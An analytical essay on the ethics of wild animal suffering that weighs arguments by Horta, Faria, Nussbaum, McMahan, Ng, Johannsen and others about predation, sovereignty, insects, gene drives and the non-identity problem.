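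The two sides disagree most about habitat. In his 2013 paper, Horta denies that losing wilderness is bad for animals merely because fewer of them will exist. Animals that never exist lose nothing, and he believes most of them would have had bad lives. Sue Donaldson and Will Kymlicka, the political philosophers he was criticising, reply that an animal that would have been better off unborn may still not be better off dead, so bulldozing a habitat harms even the short-lived animals living there. That is a good objection to bulldozing, but it doesn't show that we have to keep a habitat for the sake of animals not yet conceived. Whether we do depends on the balance of enjoyment and suffering in their lives, which is unknown.

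### Faria's replies and what the reviewers made of them

Faria devotes most of her book to answering objections, which she sorts using Albert Hirschman's scheme for arguments against social reform. The objections in this scheme are that helping might backfire (perversity), achieve nothing (futility) or damage something else we value (jeopardy). She adds objections about our relationships with animals, priorities and whether the problem is tractable.

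Faria answers the perversity and futility objections with the reversal test, which she takes from Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord. Suppose someone opposes an attempt to reduce suffering in nature because it would turn out badly. We ask whether an attempt to increase suffering would turn out badly too. If the answer is yes, the objector has to explain why the present amount is the best we can get, and may just be attached to the status quo. If the answer is no, the objector admits that we can change nature and has to explain why we could only change it for the worse. Milburn (2023) calls the test elegant in *Catia Faria, Animal Ethics in the Wild*, a review of her book. But the objector can easily explain the second case, because complicated things, such as watches, are easier to break than to repair. This excuses us from large-scale intervention while we don't know how to do it well, but it doesn't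 excuse us from trying to learn.

Faria also argues that people who think intervention would jeopardise other values must show that the status quo is optimal for those values and that the values matter more than the animals' welfare. Milburn rightly finds this too demanding. Someone can oppose draining a marsh because it would damage the marsh, without believing that the marsh is already as good as it could be. Faria's better reply is that if the value of an ecosystem outweighs the suffering of the animals in it, then either it also outweighs human suffering on the same scale, or we are discounting the animals' suffering because of their species. Milburn suspects that some environmentalists will accept one of these conclusions, but agrees that having to do so should worry them.

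The objection from relationships matters most for whether there is a duty at all. The philosopher Clare Palmer holds that we must not harm wild animals, but that we normally owe help only to those with whom we have some special relationship, for instance because people have already harmed them or made them dependent. Helping the rest is permissible but not required. Faria replies that a view on which we needn't help a stranger even when doing so requires no sacrifice is hardly acceptable. Milburn rightly points out that this doesn't refute Palmer's view on its own terms, and that a reader who is willing to deny duties to distant strangers can reject Faria's argument. But that reader would have to say that we may ignore a distant child whom we could save without any sacrifice, or else explain, without mentioning species, why the child is different from the chimpanzee.

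Milburn thinks any duty to reduce wild animal suffering is probably not a duty of justice. We may not violate rights to fulfil it, so we cannot shoot the lion to save the gazelle, and it would not be the state's business. It would also often be weaker than our duties to people and domesticated animals. These limits would still allow vaccination. In another review, *Catia Faria. Animal Ethics in the Wild*, Bobier (2023) asks what the duty demands of someone who lives in a city, far from any wilderness. He also wonders whether Faria has to defend zoos, where deer do not starve and mountain lions do not kill them. Horta answered a similar worry by saying that zoos exploit animals for profit, whereas helping wild animals would be more like running a sanctuary. This does not fully answer Bobier, because even a well-run sanctuary confines animals.

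### Competence and sovereignty

Tom Regan advised letting wild animals be, out of respect for their competence. The philosopher Carl Cohen had asked why we would save a human baby from a lioness but not a baby zebra. In the preface to the 2004 edition of *The Case for Animal Rights*, Regan answered that young children cannot survive without us, whereas both predator and prey animals have the natural abilities to live on their own.

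That is a fair description of an adult zebra, but a baby zebra has no more chance against a lioness than a child has. The description fits r-selected species such as cod even less well, because almost all newly hatched cod die despite having the natural abilities of their species. It seems odd to withhold help out of respect for abilities that so rarely keep them alive.

Donaldson and Kymlicka gave the idea a political form in their 2011 book *Zoopolis*. They regard wild animals as members of sovereign communities with a right to their own territory. A sovereign community must be able to respond to the challenges it faces and provide a setting in which its members can grow and flourish. We may help it as we might help a foreign country, by relieving a disaster or stopping a lethal epidemic, but we may not remake it by ending predation or altering the food cycles on which it depends.

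Horta thinks that most animals fail both conditions. An animal that dies shortly after birth has not met its challenges and has had no chance to flourish. If animal communities are states, he argues, they are failed states in a permanent humanitarian catastrophe, with no better past to restore. Many animals do not belong to communities in any political sense, because parasites and hosts, or predators and prey, cooperate no more than warring armies do. Donaldson and Kymlicka had argued that a life without risk would be impoverished for animals, as it would be for a child. Horta answers that we would pull children out of water full of crocodiles even if they found it thrilling.

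Donaldson and Kymlicka (2013), in *A Defense of Animal Citizens and Sovereigns*, reply that sovereignty protects those who depend on a territory from invasion and displacement, whether or not they govern it well. Lions and gazelles both depend on theirs. They add that we would not let Japan take over Honduras just because Honduras has more murders. They concede that many animals in r-selected species have little chance of an autonomous and flourishing life, but argue that we could save these animals only by turning the world into a zoo. To keep falcons from eating songbirds, we would have to confine both, which would take freedom away from the many animals that can live well in the wild.

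This is a good case for keeping settlers and mining companies out, but it gives much less reason to keep out people who come to help. To exclude helpers, Donaldson and Kymlicka need the claim that saving animals on a large scale requires confining them. That is true of separating falcons from songbirds, but not obviously true of Horta's food and contraceptives. The comparison with Honduras also depends on most Hondurans surviving to adulthood. If all but a handful of Honduran children died within a week of birth, we would not think that respect for the Honduran way of life obliged us to stay away. Donaldson and Kymlicka say that we should accept predation as a parameter of wild lives, as we accept that humans are mortal. But they add that we try to prevent *early* human deaths, and most wild animals die early.

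Their argument is stronger for long-lived social animals. Horta grants that some herds and packs have leaders who decide where to migrate and when to fight. A policy that broke up elephant families to spare them some hunger might well do more harm than good. But the autonomy of one species cannot settle what we owe to another. Chimpanzees, for example, have some of the best claims to run their own affairs, but those claims don't determine what we owe to the colobus monkeys they hunt.

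### Nussbaum's stewardship

The philosopher Martha Nussbaum doubts that leaving wild animals alone is possible. She applies to animals the capabilities approach, which she and the economist Amartya Sen first developed for human societies. On this view, justice requires giving each sentient creature the chance to live its characteristic form of life. A review of her book *Justice for Animals* in the magazine Asterisk explains that this makes letting a wild animal die of a treatable illness no different in principle from letting a child die of one.

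In *A Peopled Wilderness* (2022), an essay for The New York Review of Books drawn from the book's tenth chapter, Nussbaum argues that no place is free of human control. African governments decide who may enter their reserves, fight poachers and spray against tsetse flies. City lights kill migrating birds, and noise and plastic harm whales. The Ala-Archa park in Kyrgyzstan has separate zones for hikers, animals and breeding, which all need constant management. We can therefore choose only between kinds and degrees of stewardship, and in her view a steward who watched animals starve or die of preventable disease would be callous. Nussbaum accepts that ignorance and respect for animals' choices are reasons to hold back, but she doesn't think they are decisive. We blame parents who refuse vaccinations out of ignorance, and we don't usually call public health insurance paternalistic. She concludes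 that where we can protect animals from flood, famine and drought, "it seems that we must".

She overstates how much we control. Plastic pollution harms whales, but that does not mean people manage their lives, and Donaldson and Kymlicka point out that degrees of wildness matter even if hardly any place is pristine. Where her description is accurate, though, it helps to answer Palmer, because running the reserve where an elephant lives seems to be the kind of relationship that could create a duty to help it. Faria's argument does not depend on such a relationship, because she holds that the ability to help is enough.

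### Predation at the margins

Nussbaum is more cautious about predators, although she thinks predation is a real problem. She rejects the view, held by some philosophers, that being food for others is part of how a prey animal flourishes, because a gazelle aims to live its own life, not to be eaten. She writes that to call being torn apart the destiny of antelopes is like calling rape the destiny of women. Clare Coffey (2023), in *Nature, Toothless and Declawed*, objects that rape is a wrong done by a moral agent, which a wild dog is not. This is a good reason to avoid the comparison, but Nussbaum's claim about the gazelle does not depend on it.

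If the gazelle is entitled to its characteristic life, the lion seems entitled to hunt. Nussbaum responds by describing the lion's capability more generally. We could say that a cat needs to kill small birds, or that it needs to use its predatory abilities and avoid frustration. She prefers the second description because cats with toys and scratching posts do not seem miserable. Zoos sometimes give a tiger a weighted ball for the same purpose, and the San Diego Zoo has hidden meatballs for its leopards to hunt. Nussbaum objects that the meatballs only move the suffering to a factory farm, and she would prefer laboratory-grown meat.

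Nussbaum knows of no substitute for hunting that could be offered in the wild without separate enclosures, and nobody can say how far a substitute would satisfy an eagle. For now she would therefore interfere "only at the margins". For example, we could stop making money from what she calls sado-tourism. On a reserve in Botswana, tourists in her jeep left camp at four in the morning to watch wild dogs tear an antelope apart, and she believes that demand for such sights leads managers to keep predator numbers up.

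Nussbaum's other examples protect particular animals. A sanctuary outside Wellington, New Zealand, has surrounded many acres with netting too high for rats, rabbits or cats to get over, while the birds can fly out. In Chicago, after a skunk ate the three eggs of a pair of piping plovers, the park authorities put a stronger enclosure round the nest. Four chicks hatched in July 2021 and two reached young adulthood. Predators apparently killed the others once they left the enclosure. Nussbaum would probably not have protected them further, since they had to learn how to be plovers. She admits that the New Zealand fence may just send the predators after other small animals, which makes her approval "questionable". The plover case raises another difficulty, because people guarded these birds for their rarity. Nussbaum holds that only individuals can suffer injustice, so a pigeon's eggs should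 have much the same claim to protection.

Nussbaum gives two reasons for rejecting McMahan's proposal to engineer predation out of existence. She argues that the proposal shows no respect for predators, who are not to blame for their tendencies, and that it would cause chaotic growth in the number of prey. The first reason needs more argument, because McMahan did not propose to punish predators, and animals don't have to be guilty of anything for us to limit their numbers. Nussbaum herself would rather limit the fertility of rats than kill them. The second reason is McMahan's own Counterproductivity Objection, which he hoped to meet by controlling the fertility of herbivores. The objection is sound as long as we cannot do that reliably, and Nussbaum presents it as a point about what we are currently unprepared for.

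The biologist Adam Wilkins objected in a letter to the magazine that nature is indifferent rather than cruel, and that most vertebrate species need large untouched areas more than they need our help. He said that wild animals mostly go about their business in peace, since permanent stress would kill them, and that Nussbaum treats predators as "bad guys who need to be rehabilitated". Nussbaum replied that she blames no animal, and that when she called nature cruel she was following John Stuart Mill, who was mocking believers in a benevolent natural order. She added that setting aside a third or a half of the planet, as some scientists propose, would be a massive human intervention. She is right, although drawing a boundary does not commit us to managing everything inside it. Wilkins's remark about peaceful animals is a useful correction to the idea that life in the wild is a constant chase,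 but the animals that biologists see going about their business are mostly the ones that survived.

### The insects

Another correspondent, Perry Link, asked Nussbaum how we can justify spraying tsetse flies to help other animals. She answered that when two moral demands conflict, we should ask whether every option involves doing wrong. If so, the choice is tragic, and we should do the least harm we can, acknowledge the guilt, and work towards a world in which nobody has to make such a choice. Experiments on sentient animals are an example, and she hopes that computer simulation will replace them. She doesn't consider killing tsetse flies tragic, because she believes that insects are not sentient and that only sentient beings can suffer injustice.

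This belief leaves insects outside the scope of justice. Most wild animals are invertebrates, and insects are a very large share of them, so it excludes most animals by number, including a great many of those that die almost as soon as they hatch. It also makes a large amount of predation harmless, and Nussbaum says that insects are a permissible source of food for many creatures. If she is wrong, a swallow feeding its chicks spends the day killing animals that have claims of justice, and the spraying that she cites as good stewardship becomes a tragic choice. Coffey calls it a liability for the theory that new research could move this boundary. *Asterisk* raises a related doubt about animals such as shrimp, which might feel pain without having the significant aims that Nussbaum's theory protects.

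Horta and Faria's argument is less exposed to this risk, because they can discount an insect's possible suffering by its probability, as Horta did with young cod. Even then, the possible suffering of insects might outweigh any good we could do for elephants and plovers. Nussbaum's threshold avoids that result, but it does not exclude every animal that has huge numbers of young. Fish and frogs also lose nearly all their young, and if those young are sentient, her theory gives each of them a claim to a full life that almost none will have.

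## Would better technology justify intervening on a large scale?

Ng, McMahan and Nussbaum all advise against changing whole ecosystems on present knowledge. Ng agreed that the ecological system is too dangerous to tamper with at our current level of science. All three base this advice on our ignorance, which can end. What would they have to accept if it did?

### Ng on lower birth rates

Ng thought the most promising change would be for animals to have fewer young. Suppose that each animal reproduces alone, and that its lifetime welfare is +2 if it lives to breed and −1 if it dies earlier. If an adult has ten offspring and three survive, their total welfare is 3 × 2 − 7 × 1 = −1. If it has five and two survive, the total is 2 × 2 − 3 × 1 = +1. Both populations grow, so the difference compounds. Starting with ten adults, large broods produce total welfare of −10, −30 and −90 in the first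 three generations, and −34,867,844,010 twenty generations after the first. Small broods produce 10, 20 and 40 in the first three generations, and 10,485,760 twenty generations after the first.

Real populations can't grow like this for long. In a stable population, one offspring per adult survives, so an adult with b offspring adds 2 − (b − 1), or 3 − b. The total is −7 for ten offspring and −2 for five. On Ng's figures, halving the births would remove most of the misery, but the total would be positive only with fewer than three offspring per adult. These hypothetical figures show only that breeding less can raise welfare if animals that die young have bad lives.

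One might expect fewer births to mean fewer animals. Ng replied that this need not happen in the Lotka-Volterra model, a standard description of two species competing for resources. The number of animals in the first species, N₁, changes at the rate

dN₁/dt = r₁N₁(K₁ − N₁ − aN₂)/K₁.

Here r₁ is the rate at which the species would grow without crowding, K₁ is the number its environment could support without the other species, and a measures how much each member of the other species crowds it. The population stops changing when the bracket equals zero, and r₁ is not in the bracket, so a slower breeder reaches the same equilibrium later. Ng reported that the result also holds for more than two species and other relationships, such as symbiosis.

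The competition model assumes that K₁ stays the same when births fall. That is reasonable if a shortage of nest sites limits the population, because the surplus young would have died anyway. But if frost kills nine in ten of the young however many there are, half as many eggs will yield half as many adults. The model also leaves out the animals that eat the young. In the simplest predator-prey equations, lowering the prey's growth rate doesn't change their equilibrium number but reduces the number of predators in proportion. The model has no bad winters either, from which a slow-breeding population might never recover, and no evolution, which would favour any mutant with a larger brood.

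Ng asked whether we should cautiously go ahead or postpone indefinitely if we could one day confidently reduce animals' suffering enormously, at a small cost and a very small risk to ourselves. He compared this with rich countries helping poor ones to develop at a very small risk to the global environment, and he clearly expected us to say that we should go ahead. So Ng seems committed to saying that we should intervene when his conditions hold, not just that we may. But his conditions cover only the cost and risk to us. Anyone acting for the animals' sake should also want the risk to the animals to be very small, including the risk to predators with less to eat.

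### Do we already have a reason to develop the ability?

McMahan thinks we will probably learn enough about ecology to eliminate predation while keeping ecosystems stable. He thinks ecology may surprise us as nuclear physics did. In 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford, who had split the atom, said that anyone who expected power from it was talking "moonshine". We would gradually make ecosystems more like certain islands, where conscious animals have flourished for long periods without predators. McMahan argues that if we would have a moral reason to use the ability to eliminate predation, we have a reason now to hasten its arrival.

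The inference is correct, since a reason to pursue an end is normally a reason to acquire the means. The strength of that reason depends on the chance that the research will succeed, what else the money could do, and how else people might use the results. Rutherford's discovery also led to the atomic bomb, a danger that McMahan mentions in passing. We can learn little about ecology from one expert who was too pessimistic about physics. Delon and Purves, in *The Problem of Wild Animal Suffering*, hold that we first need models that reliably predict how an intervention would affect biodiversity, the working of ecosystems, and the animals' welfare. McMahan could agree, and he accepts that concentrating on human misery seems more important for now.

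*Précis of Wild Animal Ethics*, the philosopher Kyle Johannsen's summary of his 2021 book, argues that we have a collective duty to research large-scale help for wild animals and then, cautiously, to provide it. Johannsen is not a utilitarian, and he limits this duty. We may not take away the liberty of animals that can manage their own lives, and nobody has to make a very large sacrifice, though taxes could spread the expense. We also may not destroy habitats to prevent bad lives, because this would kill adult animals whose lives are worth living.

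Johannsen also thinks we should not worry too much about unforeseeable harms, because we can be excused for them when we need to act to prevent death or great suffering. This is too lenient for an intervention that spreads by itself, because the people who release it know it could have side effects, even if they don't know which ones.

### Gene drives

Johannsen has in mind a gene drive, which spreads an inherited change through a wild population. Animals usually have two copies of each gene, on matching chromosomes, and pass only one to each offspring, so a new gene on one chromosome normally reaches about half of them. Scientists can use the gene-editing tool CRISPR to add machinery that cuts the matching place on the other chromosome. The cell repairs the cut by copying the new gene into it. The animal then has two copies and passes the gene to nearly all its offspring, in which the process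 repeats. A gene can spread this way even if it does its carriers some harm, but only in species that reproduce sexually.

In *Editing Nature*, Johannsen (2020) prefers gene drives to fences and contraceptives because gene drives would harm a few laboratory animals at the start, while the other methods would restrict whole populations permanently. Ideally, he would turn predators into herbivores and make animals with huge broods have fewer young and look after them. If this proves unsafe, his second choice is a genetic painkiller. Researchers have engineered mice that still feel pain but seem to mind it less. Johannsen admits that suffering helps animals learn what to avoid, and that dulling it might also dull pleasure. He therefore suggests limiting the effect to the first few weeks of life, when most of the young die. He would reserve extinction for creatures such as the screw fly, a parasite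 whose larvae eat the flesh of living mammals and which he believes has no morally relevant interests.

The philosopher David Pearce wants to use biotechnology to abolish suffering. In BLTC's *Compassionate Biology*, he begins with SCN9A, a gene that helps build the channels through which nerves send pain signals. Some rare variants abolish pain, which is dangerous, but others make it mild without greatly impairing the animal's ability to function. Pearce would spread the mild variants through wild species. He estimates that this would cost about $10,000 per species and take two or three years for a fast-breeding insect, two or three decades for a small vertebrate and two or three centuries for elephants. Before CRISPR, he writes, helping insects and small rodents looked like a task for mature nanotechnology or "posthuman superintelligence".

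The estimate is low because it covers little more than making the edit. Pearce also calls for pilot studies, computer models and safeguards, which would surely cost far more. He notes that variants of SCN9A affect the sense of smell, which many animals rely on to find food and detect danger. Reducing Suffering's *Will Gene Drives Reduce Wild-Animal Suffering?* adds that making all animals less sensitive to pain would dramatically change ecosystems. Pearce also expects a drive that harms its carriers to break down eventually, so people would have to replace it. Johannsen, by contrast, claims that gene editing needs no maintenance.

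In *Nature without Suffering* (2024), Bruers, Davis, Pearce and colleagues argue for turning predators into herbivores over many generations. They point out that evolution has already done this several times, as with the giant panda, whose ancestors ate meat. They think we could do it deliberately with gene editing, selective breeding and perhaps new artificial intelligence systems. Unlike most writers on the subject, they say exactly what their argument would establish. If it is sound, individuals are *permitted* to use safe and effective methods, society *should* use them, and we should at least begin the research.

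The technology is a long way from giving a wolf the teeth, gut and desires of a herbivore, which is a much harder task than spreading sterility. Laboratories have used gene drives to spread genes for female sterility and for resistance to malaria parasites through mosquito populations. HedWeb's *Gene Drives & the Engineering of a Kinder Biosphere*, which promotes Pearce's programme, reports that contained field trials have suppressed mosquitoes that transmit malaria. Work on mammals is at an earlier stage. University of Edinburgh researchers describe a proof-of-concept study in mice, which they hope will lead to a way to control pests by making nearly all their offspring male.

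### What respect for predators rules out

If ecologists could predict everything a gene drive would do, we could avoid the drives that would cause collapse or overpopulation, but we still wouldn't know whether we would be wronging the predators. Nussbaum objects that engineering predation away would show them no respect, but it is unclear whether she means this objection to be permanent. Her essay for The New York Review of Books does not suggest that more knowledge would remove it. But in her reply to Link and Wilkins, she rejects engineering the *extinction* of predators, and adds that if there turn out to be ways of avoiding the harm they do, "we should contemplate trying them". Coffey's review in The New Atlantis also takes her to believe that our ignorance may not always limit us.

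For predators already alive, the objection seems to hold only until a substitute satisfies them. Bruers and colleagues suggest robots that imitate prey and release laboratory-grown meat when caught. These would let a tiger hunt substitute prey outside an enclosure, which Nussbaum thought impossible, although people would have to repair and restock the robots constantly. If tigers enjoyed the chase as much as before, they would keep the general capability that Nussbaum wants to protect.

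The Crooked Timber blog post *Nussbaum on the Animals* (2006) raises a doubt that would remain after such a success. Even if a tiger seems satisfied with a zoo's weighted ball, how can we tell whether the ball is a worthy substitute or an insult to the tiger's dignity? We can learn whether tigers are frustrated by watching them, but not whether the ability to kill has value of its own. Nussbaum assumes that it doesn't when she prefers the general description of the capability.

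Engineered herbivores would have no urge to hunt, so not hunting would not frustrate them. Changing the next generation would not alter any living tiger, though it would stop tigers from having young like themselves. Nussbaum could say that redesigning a tiger's descendants treats its way of life as a defect. But she thinks only individuals can suffer injustice, so she would have to explain which animal this wrongs. If we could foresee every consequence, her theory would give her little reason to rule out engineered herbivores, even though her essay seems to rule them out.

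### Nature's value, irreversibility and authority

Gene drives also weaken part of the argument from sovereignty, because they could help small animals without turning the world into a zoo. But a drive would still remake animal communities, which Donaldson and Kymlicka say outsiders may not do. McMahan compares predation with the Rwandan genocide of 1994, when outsiders' failure to intervene did not leave the victims free to determine their own future. The comparison helps to justify protecting prey, but it leaves open what we may do to the predators' descendants.

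Johannsen believes naturalness is valuable only because we are ignorant. A natural state of affairs is better than a botched intervention, but it loses this advantage once we know how to intervene well. People who value species or wild nature for their own sake will disagree, and no discovery in ecology could settle the matter. McMahan asks them to imagine that someone has moved all the sentient animals off an island to a place where they flourish. The island's ecosystem slowly dies, and nobody ever visits it again. He allows that this may be a loss. But if a government could either restore the island or spare thousands of patients brief, intense pain during minor surgery, he thinks it should help the patients. That seems right for one island, but much less obvious when the loss is wild nature as a whole.

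Persson's warning about irreversible steps applies especially to a gene that spreads by itself, though better design could help. A daisy-chain drive has a series of parts, each of which drives the next. Nothing drives the first part, so it disappears from the population, then the second does, and eventually the drive stops. Pearce suggests that regulators might license a drive only if its makers have a second one ready to reverse it. Bruers and colleagues argue that it would probably be easier to make a herbivorous wolf carnivorous again than to bring back an extinct species. They cite researchers who made voles more predatory by selective breeding. But reversing the genetic change would not restore any other species that had died out in the meantime.

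Someone would also need the authority to release the drive. Animals cross borders, so one country's decision could change another country's wildlife. Pearce asks whether private groups or the United Nations should be in charge, and warns that a modestly talented amateur could build a drive alone. Kevin Esvelt, who helped introduce CRISPR gene drives, argues in MIT Media Lab's *Gene Drive Should Be a Nonprofit Technology* that for the foreseeable future only nonprofits should develop technologies meant to alter the shared environment. Johannsen would use daisy-chain drives so that unwilling countries could opt out. He also thinks campaigners should probably not advocate gene editing yet, and should first build support for familiar measures such as vaccination.

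Letting countries opt out respects their citizens, but it leaves the animals there to suffer, and animals have no vote in any country. If Johannsen is right that we have a duty to help them, that duty includes animals in other countries. But a country that intervenes alone exposes its neighbours to a risk they have not accepted. Even with a strong reason to reduce suffering, it may therefore be wrong to intervene without agreement.

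### Would it help the animals or replace them?

Goodall helped the chimpanzee she vaccinated, but redesigning a species mostly changes which animals exist. Which gazelles are born depends on which animals mate and when, so a large change in predation will soon lead to a population of gazelles that would never otherwise have existed. Philosophers call this the non-identity problem. McMahan acknowledges it when he writes that without predation "different animals would live longer".

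In *Beneficence, Non-Identity, and Responsibility*, O'Brien (2021) imagines an island of herbivores whose young mostly starve. People use a gene drive to halve the number of births, and about half as many starve. After a few generations, none of the animals on the island would have existed without the drive, so although the result is better, it isn't better *for* any of them.

O'Brien argues that if we intervened, we would owe something to the animals that still starve. Suppose lightning is about to kill Smith, and you can swap Smith and Jones, knowing that Jones will only be injured. You may be right to do it, but you will owe Jones compensation. Similarly, if we foreseeably bring starving animals into existence, justice requires us to try to feed them. Feeding them will affect which animals exist next, and so create further duties. O'Brien thinks these duties could be burdensome enough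 to make it permissible not to intervene at all.

Unlike Jones, who was safe until you intervened, the starving animals had no better life that we took away. O'Brien replies that we harm them if their lives are not worth living, which he thinks likely, and that we might owe them help even if their lives are worth living. Johannsen, in *Defending Wild Animal Ethics*, answers that human activity already affects nearly everywhere which wild animals are born. If this creates duties of justice, we already have them, and O'Brien's argument becomes a reason to intervene. Johannsen is right about what the principle implies, but the implication makes the principle harder to believe. On this principle, a driver who held up two deer at the roadside, and so changed which fawns they had, might owe something to every fawn descended from them.

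Even if we reject O'Brien's extra duties, replacement changes the argument for large-scale intervention. Some living animals would benefit, such as a gazelle that outlives the last lions. But to justify changes that last for centuries, we would have to say that a future with less suffering is better, whichever animals are in it. This is plausible, and we judge climate policies in a similar way, although they too affect which people are born. It gives us a reason to intervene, but a different one from our reason to save a drowning child or chimpanzee, who will be worse off if we walk away. Faria's pond therefore cannot show that we have a duty to redesign a species.
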